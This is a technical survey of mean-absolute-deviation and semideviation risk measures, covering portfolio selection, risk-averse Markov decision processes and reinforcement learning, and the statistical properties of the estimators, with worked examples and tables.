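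One experiment contradicts them. In *Portfolio selection problems in practice*, Cesarone, Scozzari and Tardella (2011) limited the number of assets in a portfolio and found the variance model easier to solve than the MAD model. However, they solved the variance model with an algorithm designed for it and the MAD model with CPLEX, a general commercial solver. The result shows that a specialized algorithm can outweigh the benefit of linearity, but it does not show that quadratic problems of this kind are easier in general.

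### Heavier penalties on deeper shortfalls

The linear program charges the same for each dollar of shortfall, however deep, which is why the MAD cannot distinguish the ±20 coin flip from the rare ±1,000 gamble. Michalowski and Ogryczak change this without giving up linearity. They add a second penalty on the part of each shortfall that exceeds the average shortfall. With L for the semideviation, the score is

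μ − λ₁L − λ₂L₂, where L₂ = E max(μ − L − X, 0).

They illustrate it with two payoffs that are mirror images of each other.

| | Payoff P | Payoff Q |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (probabilities) | 0 (0.2), 1 (0.1), 2 (0.4), 7 (0.3) | −1 (0.3), 4 (0.4), 5 (0.1), 6 (0.2) |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Semideviation L | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Deeper shortfall L₂ | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Score with λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0.25 | 2.29 | 2.19 |

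Q's shortfalls all come from one outcome far below the mean, so Q has the larger L₂. The two gambles are also no longer tied under the same weights, because the coin flip scores −6.25 and the rare gamble scores −7.48.

The investor can add further levels in the same way, each measured from a lower threshold. If the weights never exceed 1 and never increase from one level to the next, a dominated portfolio cannot score higher than one that dominates it. The score is then a weighted average of the mean, the mean after capping the payoff at its mean, the mean after capping it again at that new mean, and so on. Capping each portfolio's payoff at its mean preserves dominance between portfolios, so repeated capping does too.

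An earlier proposal by Konno lacks this protection. It penalises shortfalls below a fixed fraction of the mean, such as half. Consider a free ticket with a 1% chance of $100, which has a mean of $1, a semideviation of $0.99 and an average shortfall of $0.495 below half its mean. With weights of 0.8 on the semideviation and 0.5 on the shortfall, the ticket scores −0.04 under Konno's criterion, so an investor following it would refuse the ticket. Under Michalowski and Ogryczak's criterion, the ticket scores 0.20 with the same weights.

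In the linear program, each level adds one variable and one constraint per period. The decreasing weights also ensure that overstating the average shortfall cannot improve the objective. Overstating it would lower the deeper shortfalls, but when λ₁ is at least λ₂, the added penalty is at least as large as the reduction.

With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.25, the best share of A in the two-asset example falls from 1/3 to 5/16. Period 3 has the deepest shortfall, and holding less of A reduces it. The solution is still at a corner, but now the shortfall in period 1 equals the average shortfall.

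The investor's difficulty is choosing the weights. Michalowski and Ogryczak suggest powers of a single number, such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which shrink so quickly that a few levels are enough.

Gini's mean difference, based on the average distance between two independent draws, also distinguishes the two gambles and can be minimized by linear programming. But it compares every pair of periods. Ogryczak (1999), in *Stochastic Dominance Relation and Linear Programming Mean–Risk Models*, counts T² constraints for its linear program, compared with T for the MAD. For 500 daily returns, that is 250,000 constraints instead of 500.

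### Equal contributions to risk

Some investors don't trust estimates of mean returns and choose a portfolio by risk alone. Under risk parity, they set the fractions so that every asset contributes equally to the portfolio's risk. An asset's contribution is its fraction multiplied by the rate at which the risk rises as that fraction increases. Doubling every holding doubles the MAD, so these contributions add up to the portfolio's MAD.

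The corners complicate the calculation. In the two-asset example with 40% in A, the MAD is 0.8, of which A contributes 1.6 and B −0.8, because B offsets A's movements. With 30% in A, the MAD is 0.53, of which A contributes −0.4 and B 0.93. As the share of A passes 1/3, its contribution jumps from −0.44 to 1.33. At exactly 1/3, the MAD rises whether A's share is increased or reduced, so there is no single rate of change. Any split between the two extremes is valid there, including an equal one of 0.22 each. The portfolio with 1/3 in A is therefore both the risk parity portfolio and the one with the lowest MAD.

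Ararat and colleagues define a MAD risk parity portfolio as one for which some valid split is equal. They prove that exactly one exists when short selling is not allowed and no combination of the assets is free of risk. To find it, they minimise

MAD(x) − c Σⱼ ln xⱼ

for some c > 0 and then rescale the fractions to add up to 1. The logarithm falls without limit as a fraction approaches zero, so every asset keeps a place in the portfolio. It also makes the problem non-linear, and the computing advantage disappears. On one year of data for 104 bond indices, a version with the logarithms in a constraint took 31 seconds. Solving directly for equal contributions took almost 20 minutes and gave a less accurate answer.

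In tests with two years of data, risk parity based on the MAD performed much like risk parity based on the standard deviation. For funds covering 24 emerging countries, the Sharpe ratio, here the mean return divided by its standard deviation, was 0.737 with the MAD and 0.734 with the standard deviation. For a mix of commodities and Italian bonds, the ratio was higher with the MAD, at 0.245 against 0.146, but the MAD portfolio required about three times as much trading at each adjustment. This mix was only one of five collections of assets tested, and trading costs would reduce the gain.

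### The downside alternative with squares

An investor who wants to count only shortfalls, and to count large ones more heavily, can also use the semivariance. Unlike the variance, it cannot be calculated from a fixed matrix of covariances, because the periods that count change with the portfolio. In the example, the portfolio with 30% in A falls short of its mean in periods 1 and 3, and the one with 40% in A falls short only in period 3.

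The semivariance was once considered inconvenient for this reason, but a quadratic program handles it easily. The investor keeps the constraints of the linear program and replaces the average of the dₜ in the objective with the average of their squares. In the example, the semivariance is lowest with 4/13 of the portfolio, or 30.8%, in A.

*Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta, 2026) explains when to use the semivariance and when to use its square root, the standard semideviation, which the paper calls semivolatility. Minimizing either gives the same portfolio. The choice matters for ratios such as the diversification ratio, which divides the weighted average of the assets' separate risks by the risk of the whole portfolio. Doubling every holding leaves this ratio unchanged under the standard semideviation but halves it under the semivariance,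 because the numerator then doubles while the denominator quadruples.

The standard semideviation also avoids the MAD's problem with risk contributions. A squared shortfall flattens out as it approaches zero, so there is no corner when a period's return lands on the mean, and each asset's contribution has a single value. For the two-asset example, the choice of measure changes the share of A only slightly:

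| Measure | Share of A for least risk | Share of A for equal contributions |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Standard deviation | 0.321 | 0.324 |
| Standard semideviation | 0.308 | 0.309 |

Cesarone and colleagues then tested whether measuring only the downside improves results. They used 30 stocks from the Dow Jones index and 84 from the Nasdaq-100, estimated each portfolio from two years of daily returns, and held it for a month before repeating the process. The table gives Sharpe ratios after trading costs of 0.5%. SD is the standard deviation, and SSD is the standard semideviation below the mean.

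| Strategy | Dow Jones, SD | Dow Jones, SSD | Nasdaq-100, SD | Nasdaq-100, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least risk | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.869 | 0.848 |
| Highest mean per unit of risk | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.811 |
| Equal contributions | 1.040 | 1.039 | 1.127 | 1.124 |
| Highest diversification ratio | 1.028 | 1.071 | 1.109 | 0.997 |

None of the differences between the two measures is statistically significant. For equal contributions, the estimates are precise enough to suggest that the choice of measure hardly matters. For the other strategies, they are too imprecise to rule out a difference large enough to interest an investor.

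The Sharpe ratio could favour portfolios built on the standard deviation because it uses that measure. The Sortino ratio, which divides the mean by a measure of downside risk, was also slightly lower for the minimum-risk portfolios based on the standard semideviation than for those based on the standard deviation. It was 1.089 against 1.101 for the Dow Jones stocks and 1.179 against 1.207 for the Nasdaq-100 stocks.

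## Penalising spread in decisions made over time

An investor who buys and holds a portfolio makes one choice, but a robot crossing a maze makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, and the decision maker chooses an action. The state and action determine the reward for that step and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

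Every policy produces a random total reward X, so a decision maker can look for the policy with the highest penalised mean, as she would when choosing between single gambles. Here, though, she learns part of the outcome while she still has choices to make.

### Why she may abandon her plan

Suppose a fair coin flip pays 100 or nothing. Whichever way the coin lands, the decision maker then chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble that adds 40 or subtracts 10 with equal probability. She puts a weight of 0.5 on the semideviation of the total.

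| Plan after the flip | Possible totals | Mean | Semideviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | −10, 40, 90, 140 | 65 | 25 | 52.5 |
| Always take the sure 10 | 10, 110 | 60 | 25 | 47.5 |

Plans that gamble after only one of the two results score in between, so before the flip she plans to gamble whatever the result. The gamble raises the mean without adding to the semideviation, because after either result both of its outcomes lie on the same side of the overall mean.

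Once the coin has landed, its result is a fixed amount, and she chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble with a mean of 15 and a semideviation of 12.5. The gamble now scores 8.75, so she takes the sure 10. She does this after either result, so she ends up following the plan that she scored at 47.5.

Her preference changed because she measured shortfalls from a mean of 65 before the flip and from 15 or 115 after it. This conflict between a plan and later choices is called time inconsistency. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, proposes that the best choice in any state should not depend on states that can no longer occur. The original plan breaks this rule because, after a lost flip, it still uses the mean of 65, which includes the 100 she did not win.

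Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace the underlying principle to Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming. The principle is that nobody should need to change a policy at a later stage if it was designed at the first stage. They call this "rather vague" because it does not specify which criterion to apply later. The decision maker can keep judging by the original mean or change the criterion so that no conflict arises between stages.

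### Committing to the first plan

If she keeps measuring shortfalls from 65 after the flip, she takes the gamble and gets the plan she wanted. Loomes and Sugden's defence of disappointment theory relied on the same fixed reference point.

The drawback is that she must act on a comparison with money she can no longer win. She also has to remember her total so far, because two people in the same state with the same options may need to act differently if one was luckier earlier. This rules out ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds one best action for each state.

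### Penalising each stage separately

The alternative is to apply the penalty at every step to the value of what follows. Ruszczyński developed this approach in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). For a penalty on the semideviation, the value of a state is the highest score, over the available actions, of

reward now + E[V′] − λ E max(E[V′] − V′, 0),

where V′ is the value of the next state. With λ = 0, this is ordinary dynamic programming.

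In the example, the calculation starts after the flip, where the sure 10 beats the gamble's 8.75. The flip therefore leads to a value of 10 or 110, which scores 60 − 12.5 = 47.5. She plans to take the sure 10 and does so. But judged by the total, she has lowered the mean by 5 without reducing the semideviation.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, explain why this is hard to avoid. They call a criterion time consistent if, whenever two plans have the same outcome now and the first is at least as good as the second from the next step onwards whatever happens, the first is also at least as good now. Given monotonicity and a version of the cash axiom, every time-consistent criterion must have this nested form.

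Penalising spread at every stage can also produce extreme caution. With a weight of 0.8 on the semideviation, the hundred coin flips that Samuelson's colleague would accept score about 4,520 if the penalty is applied once, to the total. If it is applied after every flip, each flip scores −10 and the hundred score −1,000, although the possible gains and losses are the same. A stage-by-stage penalty therefore needs a reason for the length of its stages, such as a bill due every month. Without one, the score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of stage length.

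*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a decision maker who doesn't know the transition probabilities and applies a risk measure to that uncertainty. If the measure depends only on the distribution of the return, then under mild conditions dynamic programming works only for the mean, the worst case and the best case. The paper names nested measures and adding information to the state as ways around this restriction.

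### Optimal policies for the total reward

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, study a decision maker who commits to a policy in advance. They ask what the best policy does in processes that are certain to end and never give negative rewards, specifically late in a run that has already gone well, when a sensible policy would keep collecting reward.

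Earlier work by Piribauer and others showed that, under a variance penalty, the optimal policy must instead minimise the expected further reward once the reward so far passes a certain bound. This happens because variance penalises large gains, which is a familiar fault of the measure.

A semideviation penalty avoids this for weights up to 1, or up to 1/2 on the MAD. A run that has already earned more than the highest mean any policy can achieve will finish above the mean whatever happens. If extra reward on such runs raises the mean by m, every shortfall grows by at most m, so the semideviation rises by no more than the mean does. The policy can therefore maximise expected reward once a run has passed that level.

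A counterexample by Baier and colleagues shows that the limit of 1/2 is exact. The process has a small probability p of reaching a point where the decision maker can choose how much to collect, and otherwise ends at once with nothing. For any weight above 1/2 on the MAD, the best policy collects as little as possible when p is small enough. This is the free lottery ticket example with the refusal spread over several steps.

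Baier and colleagues were surprised to find that the semivariance doesn't solve the problem at any weight. Suppose a process gives no reward on half its runs and has a mean of E. Extra reward on its best runs that raises the mean by a small amount m adds at least ½((E + m)² − E²), or about Em, to the semivariance. With weight λ, the added penalty exceeds the gain in the mean if E is above 1/λ. The standard semideviation, which they did not study, avoids this at weights up to 1, because raising the mean by m lengthens each shortfall by at most m and so raises the semideviation by at most m.

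| Penalty on | Late in a very good run, the best policy | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | must minimise further reward | never needed |
| Semivariance | may have to minimise it | sometimes needed |
| MAD, weight up to 1/2 | can maximise it | sometimes needed |
| MAD, weight above 1/2 | may have to minimise it | sometimes needed |
| Shortfall below a fixed target | can maximise it | never needed |

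The need for random choices is a peculiarity of measuring shortfalls from the mean. Baier and colleagues demonstrate it for the MAD with a weight of 4, far outside the safe range, but it also occurs within that range. Suppose one action pays 64 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, and another pays 150 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 22. With a weight of 0.5 on the semideviation, each scores 42, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 42.4. The coin toss scores higher because shortfalls are then measured from the mixture's mean of 51, instead of from 48 for the first action and 54 for the second. This lengthens the shortfall of the zero payoff, which has probability 1/4 under the first action, and shortens by the same amount the shortfall of the 22, which has probability 3/4 under the second.

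*Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) shows that random choices can also be strictly better than deterministic ones under stage-by-stage penalties. An expected-utility maximiser never gains from choosing at random, and a doctor or engineer might find it hard to defend a random decision.

### Memory and computing time

For the MAD with a weight up to 1/2, the best policy needs to depend only on the current state and the reward so far. Once that reward reaches a threshold, the highest achievable mean, the policy can depend on the state alone. Baier and colleagues find the best policy by solving a quadratic program with variables for every combination of state and accumulated reward. Both the threshold and the program can be exponentially large in the size of the problem's description.

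Deciding whether the MAD of the total exceeds a given number is PP-hard even when there are no decisions to make and the process never returns to a state, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist. The variance of the same total is easy to compute because the mean and the mean square can be built up one step at a time, whereas the MAD depends on which side of the overall mean each total lands. But finding the best policy is hard under the variance too. Deciding whether any policy exceeds a given score is EXPTIME-hard, so every method takes exponential time on some problems.

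The calculation may still be manageable in practice. Baier and colleagues applied a weight of 0.4 on the MAD to two standard models of computer protocols and solved cases with about 200,000 states in under 200 seconds. They measured only computing time and left open whether the resulting policies behave sensibly in applications.

They also offer a simpler criterion that penalises shortfalls below a target chosen in advance. This criterion is an expected utility of the total reward, so it causes no time inconsistency. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the target. Their largest case, with about 240 million combinations of state and reward, took 40 minutes. The difficulty is choosing the target, since the mean no longer sets it.

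### Learning a policy from simulated runs

When a problem is too large to solve exactly, or nobody knows the transition probabilities, a program can use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. Policy-gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters, run it many times, and shift the parameters in the direction that raises the score.

Let X be the total reward of a run, and let w be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. Moving the parameters along w makes that run more likely. The gradient of the mean, ∇μ, is E[Xw], so runs with high rewards influence it most. Luo and colleagues derive or collect the gradients for nine measures of spread. The gradient of the semideviation, L, is half that of the MAD.

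| Measure | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Variance | E[X²w] − 2μ∇μ |
| Semivariance | E[max(μ − X, 0)²w] + 2L∇μ |
| MAD | E[\|X − μ\|w] − (P(X > μ) − P(X < μ))∇μ |
| Semideviation | E[max(μ − X, 0)w] + P(X < μ)∇μ |

A run that falls 100 short of the mean gets a weight of 100 in the semideviation's gradient and 10,000 in the semivariance's. With a few dozen runs per update, one unusual run can determine the whole step. Dividing all the rewards by ten would make the updates less erratic, but with a squared penalty it could also change which policy is best.

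Luo and colleagues tested the measures in four simulated tasks, each with a region where the reward is noisy:

- a maze in which the shortest path crosses a square with a random reward and a slightly longer path avoids it
- LunarLander, where a spacecraft that lands on the right half of the ground receives an extra random reward with a mean of zero
- InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole and the reward is noisy on one side
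- HalfCheetah, a running robot whose reward is noisy behind a certain point.

In the maze, variance and semivariance gave much noisier gradients than the others and were hard to tune. The other seven measures found the safe path, although the standard deviation did worse when the noise was far from normal. The MAD and the standard semideviation were relatively stable under all four kinds of noise tested.

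In LunarLander, agents penalised for the MAD, the standard semideviation, the Gini deviation (half the average distance between two independent draws) or a deviation based on the lower-tail average all landed safely more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for the standard deviation. Agents penalised for variance or semivariance failed to learn a reasonable policy in either of the last two tasks. The MAD worked well in the pendulum task, but in HalfCheetah its policies were not among the most risk-averse, and the Gini and lower-tail deviations did better.

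Some of the trouble with variance may come from writing its gradient in a form that squares the whole reward. Because w averages zero, the same gradient can be written as E[(X − μ)²w], which squares only deviations from the mean. But the semivariance formula also squares only deviations and was still unstable, so squaring itself seems to be a large part of the problem.

These experiments compare how easily a program can learn from each measure, not how good the measures are as criteria. The noise adds spread and changes the mean little or not at all, so avoiding it is better under every measure. The learned policies also choose actions from the current state alone, although the best policy for a MAD penalty may need to track the reward so far.

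### Learning with a penalty at every stage

Newer work takes up the stage-by-stage approach, where learning has a different obstacle. A program that sees one transition from a state learns one possible next value, and a single value has no spread. Ruszczyński and Zhang's solution is to draw a small batch of N possible next states from a simulator. For gains, the program scores the batch as

(1 − κ) × average value + κ × lowest value, with κ between 0 and 1.

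The expected value of this score is itself a coherent criterion, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it.

Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, show that with two draws the criterion is the mean minus κ times the Gini deviation. Penalising the semideviation within each batch of two would give the same criterion with half the weight on the Gini deviation. The semideviation of two equally likely values is a quarter of the distance between them, so its average over batches is half the Gini deviation.

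One experiment used a simulated underwater robot that must gather information and deliver it before something destroys the vehicle. In 300 environments that the robot had not seen in training, batches of two reduced the semideviation on the unfavourable side. When the simulator used for training was inaccurate, batches of two also improved the average result. This fits the interpretation of a coherent criterion as distrust of the stated probabilities, since the inaccurate simulator made those probabilities wrong.

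The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for long problems. Ruszczyński and Zhang bound the total loss during learning by an expression that includes N^(H−1), where N is the batch size and H is the number of stages. With batches of two, this factor is 16 for five stages and 524,288 for twenty. Actual losses may be far smaller than the bound, but their tests used an assignment problem and a short-horizon betting problem.

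## Sampling error of the estimates for a single payoff

A decision maker who doesn't know a payoff's probabilities can estimate its mean and spread from n past observations X₁, …, Xₙ. The sample mean X̄ is their average. The sample MAD is their average distance from X̄,

(1/n) Σᵢ |Xᵢ − X̄|,

and the sample semideviation is their average shortfall below it,

(1/n) Σᵢ max(X̄ − Xᵢ, 0).

As with the true values, the semideviation is exactly half the MAD, so the two estimates always have the same percentage error.

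Suppose five draws of the payoff that gives 100, 60 or −40 (with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) are 100, 60, 100, −40 and 100. The sample mean is 64, the sample MAD is 43.2 and the sample semideviation is 21.6. The true values are 60, 40 and 20. If the decision maker had measured from the true mean of 60, the average distance would have been 44. The unrepresentative draws added 4 to the estimate of the MAD, and measuring from the sample mean instead of the true mean reduced it by 0.8.

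### Bias in small samples

For normal data, the sample MAD is too low on average. Each observation is part of the sample mean and pulls it closer, so Xᵢ − X̄ has a variance of σ²(n − 1)/n instead of σ². It is still normal, and the average size of a normal deviation is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected value of the sample MAD is therefore the true MAD multiplied by

√((n − 1)/n).

With ten observations this factor is 0.949, so the estimate is about 5% too low. Dividing the sum of distances by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians usually do for the variance, makes the estimate about 5% too high.

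| Observations | Sample MAD, dividing by n | Sample MAD, dividing by n − 1 | Sample standard deviation, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.6% | +11.8% | −6.0% |
| 10 | −5.1% | +5.4% | −2.7% |
| 30 | −1.7% | +1.7% | −0.9% |
| 60 | −0.8% | +0.8% | −0.4% |

Dividing the sum of absolute deviations by √(n(n − 1)) removes the bias for normal data, but not for every distribution. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, favour dividing by n − 1, but they measure deviations from the sample median, which gives a smaller sum than measuring from the mean. In their simulations with ten normal observations, this estimate was about 3% too high, while dividing by n gave one about 7% too low.

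### How an error in the mean affects the MAD

If the decision maker knew the true mean μ, the estimate would be a simple average of the distances |Xᵢ − μ|, and the standard theory of averages would apply. Using X̄ instead changes the distances. If X̄ is too high by a small amount δ, nearly every observation below the mean is δ further from X̄ than from μ, and nearly every observation above it is δ closer. The average distance therefore changes by about δ(p − q), where p is the share of observations below the mean and q is the share above it.

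Let F be the distribution function of the payoff, so that F(μ) is the probability of landing at or below the mean. If the payoff has no positive probability of landing exactly on its mean, the two shares approach F(μ) and 1 − F(μ), and Segers's expansion is

sample MAD − MAD ≈ (average of |Xᵢ − μ| − MAD) + (2F(μ) − 1)(X̄ − μ).

The bracket on the left is the error from averaging a limited number of distances. The last term is the error from estimating the mean. Observations between μ and X̄ don't follow the simple rule, but Segers proves that their share of the sample shrinks to zero and each one changes the sum by at most a fixed multiple of |X̄ − μ|. Their total effect is therefore negligible in large samples.

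When the payoff also has a finite variance, the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

Var(|X − μ| + (2F(μ) − 1)X).

For a symmetric payoff, F(μ) = 1/2 and the last term disappears. Having to estimate the mean then does not make the estimate less precise in large samples, because an error in the mean increases some distances and decreases others, and these changes cancel out.

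Estimating the mean can greatly increase the sampling variance when the payoff is lopsided. An exponential payoff with mean 1 is below its mean with probability 0.632, so the weight on the error in the mean is 0.264. A few very large observations raise both the average distance from the mean and the sample mean, so the errors in the two tend to have the same sign. The limiting variance of the estimated mean absolute deviation is 0.778, compared with 0.459 if the mean were known.

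Segers also covers observations that depend on one another, such as daily returns. Calm and turbulent days tend to cluster, so distances from the mean on nearby days are positively correlated even if the returns themselves are not. For a symmetric payoff, the limiting variance is then Var(|X − μ|) multiplied by one plus twice the sum of the correlations between distances one day apart, two days apart, and so on. If those correlations were 0.2, 0.18, 0.162 and so on, falling by a tenth with each extra day of separation, their sum would be 2 and the multiplier 5. A thousand days of returns would then give an estimate of the MAD about as precise as one from 200 independent days.

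### Normal and Laplace data

The MAD and the standard deviation are different quantities, so to compare their estimates fairly, we divide the error of each estimate by the true value of the quantity it estimates. The relative standard error is the typical size of this proportional error.

For a symmetric payoff, the limiting variance of the sample MAD is Var(|X − μ|) = σ² − MAD². Dividing by MAD² and taking the square root gives a relative standard error of

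√(σ²/MAD² − 1) ÷ √n.

For normal data σ²/MAD² is π/2, so the result is √0.571/√n, or 0.756/√n.

The sample variance is nearly an average of squared deviations, so its limiting variance is E[(X − μ)⁴] − σ⁴. A small percentage error in the variance becomes half that percentage in its square root. The relative standard error of the sample standard deviation is therefore

½ √(E[(X − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 1) ÷ √n.

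The fourth-power ratio is 3 for normal data, which gives ½√2/√n, or 0.707/√n.

The relative efficiency of the MAD is the squared ratio of these errors, (0.707/0.756)². Its exact value is 1/(π − 2), or about 0.876. An analyst using the MAD needs about 114 normal observations to match the precision that the standard deviation achieves with 100.

For Laplace data, the order reverses, and the MAD has the smaller relative standard error. The variance is twice the squared MAD, so the relative standard error of the MAD is √(2 − 1)/√n = 1.00/√n. The fourth-power ratio is 6, so the relative standard error of the standard deviation is ½√5/√n = 1.118/√n. The efficiency of the MAD relative to the standard deviation is therefore 1.25.

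| Payoff | MAD, error × √n | Standard deviation, error × √n | Relative efficiency of the MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.577 | 0.447 | 0.60 |
| Normal | 0.756 | 0.707 | 0.876 |
| Student t, 15 degrees of freedom | 0.795 | 0.798 | 1.01 |
| Laplace | 1.000 | 1.118 | 1.25 |
| Exponential | 1.199 | 1.414 | 1.39 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.922 | 1.414 | 2.35 |

Which measure can be estimated more precisely depends on the shape of the distribution. According to *The Distance Standard Deviation* (2017), the sample standard deviation is as efficient as the maximum likelihood estimator for normal data but only 80% as efficient for Laplace data. The mean deviation is fully efficient for Laplace data and 87.6% efficient for normal data. The maximum likelihood estimate is the scale that makes the observed data most probable, and in large samples no regular estimator is more precise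 when the assumed shape is right.

These large-sample figures overstate the MAD's advantage in small samples from heavy-tailed data. Gerstenberger and Vogel simulated 100,000 samples of each size. For Student t data with five degrees of freedom, the relative efficiency was 1.28 with 10 observations, 1.67 with 50 and 1.98 with 500. The advantage is smaller with 10 observations because most samples of that size contain no extreme observation to distort the standard deviation.

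### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

Astronomers needed a measure of spread to report the accuracy of their observations. The astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in a 1914 book on the movements of stars that the mean absolute error could work better in practice than the mean square error, even though theory favoured the latter. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in an astronomy journal with *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (1920), which compared the two methods for normal errors and arrived at the 88% figure.

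Two years later, Fisher (1922) generalized the comparison by defining a statistic as efficient if its large-sample distribution is normal with the smallest possible standard deviation. By this criterion, the standard deviation is better than the mean absolute deviation for normal data, and *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) calls the standard deviation the "tentative winner" of what statisticians now call the Eddington–Fisher debate.

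Fisher's calculation was correct, but it applies only when the data are exactly normal. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey asked what would happen if the data departed very slightly from normality. In his model, most observations come from a normal distribution, and a small share ε comes from another normal distribution with the same mean and three times the standard deviation.

| Share of wide observations | MAD, error × √n | Standard deviation, error × √n | Relative efficiency of the MAD |
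|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.756 | 0.707 | 0.876 |
| 0.175% | 0.763 | 0.763 | 1.00 |
| 0.8% | 0.787 | 0.915 | 1.35 |
| 5% | 0.904 | 1.290 | 2.03 |

Tukey put the break-even share of wide observations at 0.8%. Hampel (1973) gives a corrected value of 0.18% in *Robust Estimation* and credits it to Peter Huber. Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate 0.175%. By these later values, fewer than two wide observations in a thousand are enough to cancel the standard deviation's advantage.

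Even a few wide observations matter because the precision of the estimated standard deviation depends on fourth powers. An observation with three times the usual standard deviation has an average fourth power 81 times as large. If 0.175% of observations are wide, they raise the average fourth power by 14%, the variance by 1.4% and the MAD by 0.35%.

An analyst could hardly detect contamination this slight, because about two-thirds of the wide observations fall within three ordinary standard deviations of the mean, where they look like all the others. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey's message was that some conventional methods are extremely sensitive to seemingly negligible departures from their assumptions.

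Real data usually depart further from the normal distribution than this. Hampel reviewed checks on engineering, industrial, medical and seismological records and concluded that typically 5–10% of values are wrong. Even careful measurements had heavier tails than the normal distribution. He cites Harold Jeffreys, who analysed nine long series and found that Student t distributions with about five to nine degrees of freedom described the errors well. For data of that shape, Hampel puts the efficiency of the standard deviation at 40–83% of the best possible.

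Eddington's practical advice therefore works well for measurement errors but applies less directly to payoffs. An astronomer learns nothing about a star from a misread telescope, but a market crash is part of the risk of owning shares. An estimator that reacts weakly to a crash is more stable partly because it measures a quantity that depends less on crashes. Hampel warns that robust methods do not suit a quantity such as income, where the large values are real and the analyst wants the mean of the whole population. He recommends paying close attention to the tails in such cases.

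A single bad record can distort the MAD as well as the standard deviation. Adding one observation ten standard deviations from the mean to 99 normal observations raises the standard deviation by about 41% and the MAD by about 12%. A value far enough from the mean can make either estimate arbitrarily large.

Gerstenberger and Vogel prefer a third estimator, Gini's mean difference, which is the average distance between all pairs of observations. Its efficiency relative to the standard deviation is 0.978 for normal data, 1.21 for Laplace data and 2.15 for Student t data with five degrees of freedom. In Tukey's model, it is more efficient than the standard deviation once about three observations in 10,000 come from the wider distribution. It is also unbiased for data of every shape. An analyst who chooses between the MAD and the standard deviation purely for precision is overlooking a better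 option, although using it means penalising a different kind of spread. David (1998), in *Early Sample Measures of Variability*, attributes the large number of such measures to repeated attempts to balance efficiency against ease of computation.

### Heavy tails and slower convergence

*On the Dependence between Functions of Quantile and Dispersion Estimators* (Bräutigam and Kratz, 2019) gives conditions under which the sample MAD and the sample variance each have a normal limit, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The sample MAD requires a finite second moment, E[X²]. The sample variance requires a finite fourth moment, E[X⁴], because it averages squared deviations, whose variance involves fourth powers.

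A smaller tail index means a heavier tail. A payoff with a tail index of 3, such as a Student t with three degrees of freedom, has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. For this Student t, the sample MAD has a relative standard error of about 1.21/√n. The error of the sample standard deviation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/3).

| Tail index | Data needed to halve the MAD's error | Data needed to halve the standard deviation's error |
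|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 4 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 4 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | no true value to estimate |

Segers shows that when the variance is infinite and the tail index is between 1 and 2, the error in the sample MAD shrinks in proportion to aₙ/n, where aₙ is the size that an observation exceeds with probability 1/n. For the earlier Pareto payoff, which exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), aₙ is n^(2/3), so the error shrinks like n^(−1/3). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times when the normal limit applies.

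The limiting distribution also changes from normal to a stable distribution, the kind that sums of heavy-tailed quantities approach, with a long tail on the side of overestimates. Most samples contain too few of the huge outcomes and give a MAD that is too low, while a few samples contain one and give a MAD that is far too high. In the limit, the probability of an underestimate is one divided by the tail index. For the Pareto payoff, the sample MAD is below its true value of 2.31 in two out of three large samples.

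The sample standard deviation of the same payoff keeps growing with the sample size n, roughly in proportion to n^(1/6), so an analyst with 64 times as much data can expect a figure about twice as large. A finite MAD gives the analyst a fixed value to estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate precise.

### When the payoff can equal its mean

The normal limit also fails if the payoff has a positive probability of equaling its mean, μ. An observation at μ has a true distance of zero, but its distance from the sample mean X̄ is |X̄ − μ|. This error is positive whether X̄ is too high or too low, so the errors from such observations cannot cancel out.

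Let Y and Z be the normal limits of √n times the error in the sample mean and √n times the error in the average of |Xᵢ − μ|. Segers proves that √n times the error in the sample MAD approaches

Y(P(X < μ) − P(X > μ)) + |Y| P(X = μ) + Z.

The middle term is never negative, so the limit is neither normal nor centred on zero. Its average is P(X = μ) times the average of |Y|.

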